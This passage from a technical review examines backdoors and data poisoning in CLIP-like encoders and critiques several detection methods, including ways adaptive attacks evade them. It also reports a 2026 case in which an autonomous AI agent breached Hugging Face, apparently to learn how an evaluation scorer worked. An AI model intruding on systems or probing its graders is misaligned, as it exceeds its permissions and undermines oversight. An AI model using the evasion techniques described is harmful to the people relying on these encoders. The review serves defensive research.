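Anyone could have bought these domains at any time over several years, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already used them for poisoning. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The original files were available for CC3M. Among domains with more than ten images, a visual comparison found only one that fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more candidates, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their images.

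For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the CLIP embeddings of the original images, so they counted an image as changed if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. They examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

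The similarity test was probably sensitive enough to detect a trigger. Bansal and colleagues' faint blended trigger, for example, lowered the similarity to about 0.8 in an unpoisoned model. But nearly half of all the pictures had changed, and a few thousand domains are only about a thousandth of the affected domains. An attacker who needed only a few hundred pictures could easily have been among the rest. The check also couldn't detect website owners who altered their own pictures, or anyone who had posted poisoned pairs before LAION compiled its index. It is good evidence against a large, crude attack through purchased domains up to August 2022, but only weak evidence against other attacks.

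### Which datasets have file hashes

Carlini and colleagues propose to fix this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a file changes at all. The publisher computes a hash for every picture and adds it to the index. The downloader computes it again and throws away any picture whose hash doesn't match.

Before the researchers contacted the publishers, only two of the ten datasets, the face collections FaceScrub and PubFig, had such hashes, and most download scripts did not check them. By the paper's final version in 2024, six more had added SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B in the table. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture and which an attacker can fool. Three newer web datasets, MMC4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, appeared without hashes even after the paper's first version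 described the problem.

A published hash protects only people who check it. The researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the original hash. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of those still online, most of them presumably harmless. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's publishers made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

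Hashes also can't detect image-text pairs that were already poisoned when the publisher collected them, because those pairs get valid hashes like any others.

### A birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

The unintentional backdoor that Huang and colleagues reported in CC3M may be a case of this. Using a CLIP model they had trained on the dataset, they scored how isolated each picture's embedding was from its neighbours, then inspected the highest-scoring pictures by hand. Some were placeholders with the message that an image was no longer available, still paired with the missing pictures' captions. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

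This caption and its pictures occur 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the data. Carlini and Terzis planted fewer than half as many pairs, 300, in their main backdoor experiment. Huang and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned the cake as a natural trigger, and that adding it to any photo would make CLIP encode the photo as a birthday cake.

They tested this by trigger inversion. Let $x'$ again be an image with pattern $\Delta$ added through mask $m$, and let $z$ now be the embedding of the cake caption. The search adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

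$$-\,s\big(f(x'),\,z\big)+\alpha\,\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\,\big(TV(m)+TV(\Delta)\big)$$

The first term moves the images towards the caption, and the second penalises a mask that covers a lot of the picture. The third penalises total variation, meaning abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the result looks smooth rather than like noise. (Their printed formula has no minus sign before the similarity, which, taken literally, would move the images away from the caption.)

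The recovered pattern had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.4% on ImageNet photos with Huang and colleagues' own model. When they repeated the search on OpenCLIP's released ResNet-50, trained on CC12M, the pattern reached 98.9%.

### Did the cake pictures cause it?

The two success rates show that some patterns reliably redirect these encoders. The 798 pictures may not be why these patterns work, because a search like this can find an effective pattern even for a target that nobody has poisoned.

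As a control, Huang and colleagues repeated the search with an ordinary ImageNet class as the target, using the caption "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts gave ASRs of 45.4% and 13.1%, well below 92.4%, and they take this gap as evidence that the cake is a real trigger.

But the search for the cake pattern began with one of the cake pictures, while both shark searches began with random noise. The mask also started at 1 everywhere, so at the first step the "triggered image" was a picture of a cake, which any good encoder should match with a caption about cakes. The shark searches had to produce a shark from noise in 250 steps. These two searches had the same target and settings but gave very different results, which suggests that the starting point matters a lot.

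How serious this is depends on how far the search shrank the mask. If the penalty adds up every pixel of a 224-by-224 mask, a full mask adds a penalty of 5.0 at the setting Huang and colleagues used, while the similarity term can contribute at most 1, so the search would favor a smaller mask. They show the recovered patterns but don't report how much of the photo the patterns cover or which label counted as a success. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so they presumably added the caption to the list of candidates.

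A further problem with the result on OpenCLIP's model is that Huang and colleagues don't show that the cake pictures are in CC12M. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) say they built that dataset with a looser version of the CC3M filters. In their experiments, they left out the CC12M images that also appear in CC3M, so the two datasets overlap. They don't give the size of the overlap when describing this step, and it may not include the cakes.

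Even if the pictures are there, the captions may differ. CC3M's captions have general words such as "actor" in place of names, and their digits are also replaced, while Changpinyo and colleagues kept the original text in CC12M except for people's names. A set of cake icons with a different number on each could therefore have near-identical captions in CC3M and more varied ones in CC12M. This is a guess, but the caption reads as if a number were missing after "number".

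A simpler explanation fits both results. OpenCLIP's model was trained on several times as many pictures and is probably better at recognising objects, including cakes. If the recovered pattern still looks enough like a cake, the better encoder would score it higher, which is what happened, whether or not its training data included the 798 pictures. To separate the explanations, researchers could start the shark search from a picture of a shark, and they could train a model on CC3M without the cake pictures and then search for the cake pattern again. The second experiment would test the cause directly and take about 100 GPU-hours for one training run.

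Until someone does this, the cake is a plausible natural trigger in models trained on CC3M and a less plausible one in OpenCLIP's model. Whatever its origin, the pattern can mislead a system that uses any of these encoders.

### Words that work like triggers

CLIP can also mistake a written word for the object it names. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is called a typographic attack. It probably works because captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a package or a shop sign, so reading those words helps the encoder match pictures to captions.

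A typographic attack resembles a backdoor in that the same added pattern can make CLIP mislabel many images. But it doesn't require poisoning data or altering weights, and the attacker can choose a new target by writing a different word, whereas a planted backdoor has one or a few targets chosen before training. So someone who only wants CLIP to mislabel an object, and doesn't mind a visible note on it, has little reason to poison anything. A backdoor is more useful when a person will also look at the picture, or when the system's operator removes images that contain text.

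Typographic attacks also suggest how an inversion search could find a strong pattern for a target that nobody has poisoned. The pattern could resemble the target's written name.

### The record of real incidents

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack carried out by poisoning a web-scale dataset. None of the studies described so far reports a malicious backdoor in a widely used public vision-language encoder. However, most of them tested encoders that the researchers had poisoned themselves, and together they don't amount to a survey of the encoders people download.

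Attackers do publish imitations of well-known models. The anonymous security blog infosecge (2026) describes a repository on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026. It copied the real model's description almost word for word, and its download count rose high enough to make it look trustworthy. The security company HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May, about two days after downloads began to climb. The blog is a weak source, and the repository spread ordinary malware rather than a backdoored model. If the account is accurate, however, users downloaded a file from a stranger imitating a known publisher, which is what BadEncoder's attacker needs. Altered weights would be harder to notice than malware because they contain no malicious code for a virus scanner to find.

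More seriously, an intruder could change the files on the platform itself, so that users get an altered model from the genuine page. An intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its own models, including an internal research prototype, were responsible.

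Hugging Face stated that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform). It made a stronger claim about its container images and published software packages, which it had "verified clean". Only the weaker claim covers encoder weights. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) noted on 20 July that the investigation was still open.

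Hugging Face followed this with a technical report, which Fortune (2026) puts at 23 pages. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised change to its code, container images or packages that had reached users, and no writes to its databases from the machines it examined. Dubach notes that these findings are limited and that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder had no write access.

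The apparent motive also makes tampering with encoders less likely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how an evaluation's scorer worked. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered a CLIP file, but they don't describe a check of each model file on the platform. A user who kept a copy of an encoder from before July 2026 can check that model by comparing the copy's hash with that of the current file.

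## Tests that look for a backdoor in an encoder

Comparing hashes can't show whether a publisher's own encoder, or a fine-tuned copy of it, contains a backdoor, so finding out requires testing the encoder itself. A user can scan the whole model once before using it, or check each image as it arrives.

### Searching an image encoder for a small pattern

For each label, scanners for ordinary classifiers look for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. An encoder has no labels, but a user could scan a classifier built on it. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can miss the backdoor.

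Researchers planted a backdoor in a small encoder, using a picture of the house number "1" as the target, and trained three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner that flags scores above 2 as suspicious, gave the house-number classifier 2.18. It missed the backdoor in the classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which scored 1.23 and 1.49, because neither has the attacker's target among its classes.

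The detection method DECREE needs neither labels nor a classifier. It relies on the fact that a backdoor's trigger makes the embeddings of unrelated images much more similar. In a clean encoder, random photos had an average similarity of 0.22, and adding a trigger raised this only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE searches for any small pattern with this effect, whatever the attacker's target is.

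Let $x'_p$ and $x'_q$ again be images with a pattern $\Delta$ added through a mask $m$. DECREE starts with a random pattern and mask, adds them to a batch of ordinary images, and adjusts both to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{mean}_{p,q}\; s\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

In words, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes all the images nearly identical to the encoder. (Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, as the share of each original pixel that remains, but still minimise it. Taken literally, that would produce the largest possible trigger.)

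DECREE computes a score by dividing the size of the recovered pattern by the largest size that the encoder's images allow, and it reports a backdoor if the score is below 0.1. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, this cut-off corresponds to a solid square about 71 pixels wide. If the search recovered them exactly, Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard would score about 0.005 and BadEncoder's white corner would score about 0.05.

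Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders, 111 of them clean. The backdoors in CLIP had either a picture or a set of captions as the target:

| Encoders | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, picture as target | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, captions as target | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
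| All | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

The three misses all had captions as the target. Feng and colleagues explain that an attacker uses many captions for one class, so the triggered images cluster less tightly than when the target is a single picture. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and DECREE worked without images from the encoder's training data, which CLIP users don't have.

These results are very good, but they were obtained on strong backdoors. Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time or, for caption targets, had a z-score above 2.5. Carlini and Terzis's attack with 75 planted pairs barely reached a z-score of 2.5. Even in their main experiment, with 300 pairs, two patched images had a similarity of only 0.78. The planted patch would therefore not meet DECREE's condition of 0.99, and the search would have to find something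 stronger than the real trigger.

DECREE also gives a little evidence about OpenAI's original encoder. The 24 clean CLIP models appear to be versions of OpenAI's ResNet-50 that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, and none of them had a pattern below the cut-off. If a small patch made all images look alike to the original encoder, DECREE should have found it in the fine-tuned versions, unless the fine-tuning had removed it. But since all 24 come from the same release, their results are closer to one test of the original than to 24 independent tests.

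### What gets past DECREE

Feng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They added a term to the attacker's loss that penalises similarity among triggered images and trained one small encoder with it. The encoder's score rose to 0.14, so it passed as clean, but the ASR on a downstream classifier fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They argue that an attacker can hardly avoid this drop in ASR, because images that all resemble the target must also resemble one another.

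That is true of a single target embedding. DRUPE, designed by some of the same researchers, evaded DECREE on small encoders by using many targets, and BadVision trains the encoder to resist this kind of search. Both attacks came after DECREE, so their designers could test against it. Defenders should expect attackers to be able to do the same with any published scanner.

The form of the trigger also affects whether DECREE can detect it. A second image blended faintly over the whole picture, with a mask value of 0.1 at every pixel, has a size of exactly 0.1, which is the cut-off. A warp moves the picture's own pixels, so no fixed pattern and mask can reproduce it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole picture and on some stealthy attacks, and that it doesn't handle text triggers.

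### Searching a text encoder

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words are discrete. The search can't improve a text trigger through small adjustments, as it can by making a pixel slightly brighter. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 125 trillion three-token triggers.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a method called AMDET, which searches for a vector instead of a word. A text encoder turns each token into a vector before processing it, and AMDET inserts its own vector after the start-of-sentence marker. This vector can take any value, so the search can adjust it gradually.

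AMDET uses a side effect of text backdoors called feature assimilation in the paper. The encoder produces an output vector for every token, and when a sentence contains a trigger, these vectors become very similar, with an average similarity of around 0.8. This happens because the attention mechanism builds each token's output by mixing in information from other tokens, and in a backdoored encoder most of that information comes from the trigger.

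As a simplified example, if each word's output is 90% the trigger's vector and 10% its own content, and all these vectors are equally long and unrelated to one another, the outputs of two words have a similarity of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99. In ordinary sentences, most of the tokens' attention also goes to a single token, the opening marker, but its vector contributes little. If that vector is a tenth as long as the others, the same 90% gives a similarity of only 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.01) = 0.45. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version, but they assume this difference between the marker and the trigger rather than deriving it from the training.

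For a set of ordinary prompts $P$, AMDET looks for a vector $v$ that minimises

$$-A(P\oplus v)+\lambda\,s\big(f(P\oplus v),f(P)\big)+\gamma\,s\big(f(P\oplus v),f_{\text{anchor}}(P\oplus v)\big)$$

where $A$ is the average similarity among the output vectors of a prompt. The first term rewards assimilation. The $\lambda$ term rewards a change in the meaning of the prompt, as the encoder represents it. The $\gamma$ term compares the suspect encoder with an anchor model, a reference encoder that the method assumes to be clean, and rewards a vector to which the two respond differently. For the anchor, Wang and colleagues suggest the official CLIP or an earlier model from the same family.

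They trained 1,800 backdoored text encoders, 20 for each combination of three base models, two kinds of target and 15 trigger lengths. They also fine-tuned 1,800 clean encoders on COCO captions. The base models were CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar encoder from Google with a different loss). Precision is the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, recall is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and F1 combines the two. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, for equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

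| Base model | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 87.3% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 13% |
| CLIP | image | 87.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | text | 88.3% | 98.0% | 92.9% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | image | 87.9% | 94.7% | 91.1% | 13% |
| SigLIP | text | 100% | 79.7% | 88.7% | 0% |
| SigLIP | image | 100% | 78.7% | 88.1% | 0% |

AMDET's average F1 is 89.9%, and a scan takes five to six minutes on one consumer graphics card. Its errors differ by encoder. On CLIP and LongCLIP, it found most backdoors but also flagged about one clean model in eight, while on SigLIP it raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the backdoors.

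Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about feature assimilation and penalise it during training. They trained 75 models at each penalty strength. AMDET still detected 96% to 97% of them, and the attacks still worked at least 97.5% of the time. AMDET did better than DECREE did when DECREE's designers tried to evade it, but the attacker hid only one of the signals that AMDET uses. An attacker could also train the encoder to stay close to the anchor model or to disturb the shape of the loss surface, which AMDET also checks, but Wang and colleagues didn't test either.

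All the clean models had been fine-tuned once on everyday captions. An encoder adapted to radiology reports would differ much more from official CLIP even without a backdoor, and the anchor term rewards differences. These results don't show how often AMDET would flag such an encoder.

### Why AMDET can't vouch for official CLIP

Wang and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn. Without the term for a change of meaning, AMDET flagged every backdoored model but most of the clean ones too. Without the assimilation term, recall fell to 48.6%. Without the anchor term it fell from 97.3% to zero. (The table lists a precision of 50% beside that zero, although a test that flags nothing has no precision.)

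AMDET therefore depends on its anchor, and with official CLIP in that role it can detect a backdoor added after OpenAI's release but not one that was already there. If someone scans official CLIP against itself, the two outputs are always identical, so the anchor term never changes and the search loses the term it needs most. If official CLIP had a backdoor and a fine-tuned copy inherited it, both would respond to the trigger in the same way, and the anchor term would steer the search away from it.

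Wang and colleagues ran their search on OpenAI's official text encoder anyway and recovered a vector. When they loaded it into an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. They call this a natural backdoor feature and attribute it to a weakness of the model rather than to an attacker. It resembles the birthday-cake pattern in image encoders, but there is no candidate explanation for it in the training data.

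This finding may also explain the zero. Fine-tuned copies probably inherit the natural trigger, so without the anchor the search may find that trigger every time and never the planted one. Because AMDET discards natural triggers, it would then have nothing left to flag. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The natural trigger is also less dangerous than it sounds. Typed text can produce only the limited set of vectors in the vocabulary, while the recovered vector can lie anywhere between them. A person typing into a search box can't use it unless some word or phrase happens to have the same effect. It could matter in systems that accept vectors from outside, such as some image generators that let users load a new "word" from a file.

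### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

AMDET has to separate natural triggers from planted ones, or it would flag every CLIP model. To do this, it moves the recovered vector slightly in two perpendicular directions, computes the loss over a grid of these points, and measures the curvature at each. Each point has two curvature values, which are both positive in a bowl such as $x^2+y^2$ and have opposite signs on a saddle such as $x^2-y^2$. AMDET treats the trigger as planted if at least 80% of the values are positive, because the loss surfaces in backdoored models looked like smooth bowls and those in clean models were irregular.

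Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker optimises a planted trigger during training, so it sits at a true minimum, while nobody optimised a natural one. The explanation isn't very convincing, since AMDET finds both by minimising the same loss and should end near a minimum in either case. An attacker also changes the encoder's weights and not the recovered vector. The filter has to stand on its results, and they show a lot of overlap:

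| Share of positive values required | Precision | Recall | Clean models flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.4% | 100% | 58% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 100% | 45% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 97.3% | 31% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 25% |

Even the strictest setting flags a quarter of the clean models, and it misses a tenth of the backdoors. The 80% row uses the same settings as the main results, where AMDET flagged 13% of clean CLIP models. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the actual false-alarm rate on CLIP could be more than twice the rate in the main table.

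### What a positive result means

Half of the models in these experiments have a backdoor. The share among encoders that people download is unknown but surely much lower, so a flag on one of those is more likely to be a false alarm.

For CLIP with a text target, AMDET has a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 91.7%. These figures are consistent with flagging 275 of 300 backdoored models and 40 of 300 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.3%. If 1% of 10,000 downloadable models had a backdoor, AMDET would flag about 92 of the 100 backdoored models and about 1,320 of the 9,900 clean ones at the same rates. Precision would fall to 6.5%, with 92 backdoored models among the 1,412 flagged, because backdoored models would be a much smaller share of those tested.

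A negative result is more informative. Of the roughly 8,590 models that AMDET passes, eight have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. This holds only for the kinds of backdoor tested, which use one fixed trigger that works on any text.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flag is right, if half have a backdoor | The same, if 1% do |
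|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDET, CLIP, main results | 91.7% | 13.3% | 87% | 6.5% |
| AMDET, CLIP, ablation | 97.3% | 31% | 76% | 3% |
| DECREE, all encoders | 99.1% | 1.8% | 98% | 36% |

When backdoors are rare, false alarms on clean models therefore matter more than missed backdoors, and researchers would need to test far more clean models to measure the false alarm rate. AMDET had perfect precision on SigLIP, but even if it flagged none of 300 clean models, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a flag would be right only about 45% of the time. Running the same scan again wouldn't help much, because it would probably make the same mistake on the same model. A flag is better used as a reason for a slower check, such as testing whether the recovered pattern changes the output on new images or text.

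### Backdoors outside the encoder

A classifier can have a backdoor even if its encoder is untouched. Bai and colleagues' version of BadCLIP, for example, hides the backdoor in learned prompts. A small network takes each image's embedding and produces the vectors that come before the class name, replacing "a photo of a". The attacker trains only this network. The trigger barely changes the image's embedding, but it causes the network to produce nearly the same prompt for every triggered image, and that prompt moves the text embeddings towards the attacker's class. DECREE would not detect this backdoor, since both encoders are exactly as OpenAI released them.

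Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, test the finished classifier instead. They imagine a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its data and wants an independent check before using the result. The auditor has the weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled photos that belong to none of them. For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for faint noise $\delta$, changing each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, that minimises

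$$-\operatorname{mean}_x\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $l_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$. The search therefore raises the score of class $c$ above that of its strongest rival. It takes only 32 steps per class, so noise that works by then suggests that the classifier has a shortcut to that class. CLIP-Inspector combines the noise's success rate with the loss during the search and flags the model if one class stands out by more than two standard deviations.

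The test judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Ten of the models were clean and 40 had been backdoored with one of four attacks. It missed two backdoors and flagged one clean model, all on datasets where CLIP has trouble telling the classes apart (aircraft types, textures and satellite images). With only ten clean models and one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 45%, so the 94% accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a flag would be in practice. Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patches, couldn't separate the clean models from the backdoored ones better than chance.

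Jindal and colleagues also built an attack against their own method. It trains the classifier to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered versions, so that an approximate reconstruction won't work. This lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%, and they report that CLIP-Inspector still found the backdoor in eight of ten models. They did not count one of the other two because its reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time. However, they counted another model whose reconstructed trigger worked only 31.5% of the time, so by their own rule the result is seven of ten.

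CLIP-Inspector also found all three backdoors that Jindal and colleagues planted in CLIP's image encoder by blending in noise, a triangle or written text. Unlike DECREE, however, it needs a list of possible target classes, and an encoder for general use has no complete list. The experiments searched at most 50 classes per model and always included the right one. A 50-class scan took just under an hour on a data-centre graphics card, so scanning ImageNet's 1,000 classes could take most of a day.

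### Checking each image as it arrives

A user who can't scan the weights, or doesn't trust the scan, can check each image for a backdoor trigger while the system is running. The user can then reject any image that appears to contain one without deciding whether to discard the model.

*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with text. It asks a language model for several sentences about each class, covering, for example, a goldfish's shape, colour and behaviour. It also asks for one sentence unrelated to the class and adds it to the usual template, as in "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about a busy city street. An ordinary photo should match the class descriptions noticeably better than the prompts with unrelated text. The difference should be smaller for a triggered image, because the descriptions cover shape and behaviour that a checkerboard trigger doesn't have.

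With $g$ as the text encoder, $D_{jk}$ as the $k$-th good description of class $j$ and $R_j$ as the spoiled one, the score of an image is

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_j\Big[s\big(f(x),\operatorname{mean}_k g(D_{jk})\big)-s\big(f(x),g(R_j)\big)\Big]$$

BDetCLIP rejects images whose score is below a threshold. It needs only the embeddings, not the weights, so it also works for a model behind a paid interface. The user can have a small open language model write all the descriptions in advance. Niu and colleagues report that it detects triggered images better and faster than earlier methods that use only the image.

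The score depends on the image only through its embedding $f(x)$, so it can miss a backdoor that closely copies the embedding of a real image. BadEncoder gives a triggered image nearly the same embedding as a real picture of a truck, and the closer the two embeddings are, the closer their scores must be. If ordinary truck pictures pass the test, a triggered image from a sufficiently exact attack will pass too. The score should be most useful against backdoors that move image embeddings towards caption embeddings without making them resemble the embeddings of real photos, as image-caption pairs planted on the web may do.

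Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's region-level defence also treats CLIP as a black box. Its tests, like most of CLIP-Inspector's, used a poison rate of 10%. That is a thousand times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's main experiment, so these tests can't show whether either method would detect the weaker backdoors that poisoned web data may leave.

### Covering the picture piece by piece

BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, avoids the problem of identical embeddings by examining altered copies of the image. It needs only the image encoder and the one image, with no captions, class list or clean examples. It divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order, embedding the image after each step, until three quarters of the squares are covered.

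As the squares cover more of an ordinary photo, its embedding changes gradually. With a triggered image, the encoder responds almost only to the trigger, so covering other parts hardly changes the embedding. Once the squares cover enough of the trigger, the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the rest of the picture. BackdoorIDS measures how far apart the first five embeddings are, multiplies that distance by a fixed factor, and groups all the embeddings that lie within the resulting radius of one another. If they form more than one group, it rejects the image.

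Huang and colleagues compared it with DeDe and PatchProcessing. DeDe trains a second network to rebuild images from their embeddings and looks for bad reconstructions. PatchProcessing shuffles and drops parts of the image and checks whether the label changes. Each cell shows the share of triggered images caught, then the share of clean images wrongly rejected.

| Attack | Encoder | BackdoorIDS | DeDe | PatchProcessing |
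|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 96% / 17% | 89% / 19% | 84% / 23% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 83% / 19% | 70% / 21% | 75% / 25% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93% / 28% | 70% / 25% | 63% / 32% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 96% / 26% | 55% / 28% | 83% / 27% |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | 97% / 24% | 7% / 30% | 41% / 28% |

BackdoorIDS catches more triggered images than any other method in every row. Its weakest result is on DRUPE, but about half of the DRUPE images it missed did not set off the backdoor. Only about 8% of the triggered images both passed the check and set off the backdoor.

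False alarms are the main problem. On the CLIP ViT, BackdoorIDS reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to 4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 61.4% to 46.9%, because every rejected photo counts as an error. Triggered images are probably even rarer than backdoored models. If one upload in 10,000 carries a trigger, only about one rejected image in 2,700 would be an attack, and the user would reject a quarter of all ordinary photos.

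A coarser grid of 64 squares instead of 256 reduced wrong rejections on the CLIP ViT from 26% to 7%, and BackdoorIDS still caught 86% of the triggered images. Huang and colleagues report that a larger first group of embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero, though BackdoorIDS then catches somewhat fewer triggered images. For a service with many honest users, these settings look much more sensible than the default. The check takes about a fifth of a second per image on CLIP and adds about a third to LLaVA's answering time. On the CLIP ViT, it stopped working when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

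Huang and colleagues didn't test BackdoorIDS against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker would want the trigger's effect to fade gradually as the squares cover the trigger. They might spread many weak triggers over the picture, or train the encoder on partly covered triggers so that each one moves the embedding only part of the way to the target. Either change might weaken the attack on uncovered pictures, as happened with the adaptive attacks on DECREE and CLIP-Inspector. But DRUPE shows that the designers' first attempt to beat their own method may not predict how well a determined attacker will do later.

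## What theory says about proving an encoder clean

All the tests described so far have known ways around them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model no better test could close these gaps. How much of this result applies to CLIP depends on what the tester can see and how the model was built.

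### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier that works well but keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details. Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

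Such a backdoor is possible in any classifier if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To use the backdoor, the company signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

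A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 150,528 colour values, so a signature of a few thousand bits would fit into their lowest bits without changing any value by more than 1 out of 255. The theorem is about classifiers, but the same component could presumably make an encoder return a target embedding instead of a label. People who use an encoder through a paid interface therefore can't rule out a backdoor, however many queries they send.

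Someone who has the weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. Their proofs for the case where the weights are visible cover much simpler models, with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. One kind applies a cosine to the layer's weighted sums (random Fourier features), and the other applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

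In the cosine network, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like ordinary Gaussian noise, but adding a secret vector to any input flips the sign of every hidden feature, and therefore of the decision, which is a weighted sum of those features. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof for the ReLU network relies on a different problem, finding a small group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

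Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive gradient descent, which changes all of CLIP's many layers. The proof also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, and someone who plants image-text pairs on the web does not control them. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors from poisoned data would not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because existing statistical defences detect traces of them.

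Later work extends the proofs to deeper models, but not to CLIP. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses its input, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. For these networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling backdoored networks from clean ones, roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ when the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$.

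Images meet the third condition, but CLIP fails the first because OpenAI trained its first layer, which in the ViT-L/14 expands each patch from 588 colour values to 1,024 numbers. The backdoor is also of a different type. It lets the key holder make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, but not steer an input to a chosen class. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the earlier cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more damaging changes to an input than the key holder can, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no advantage.

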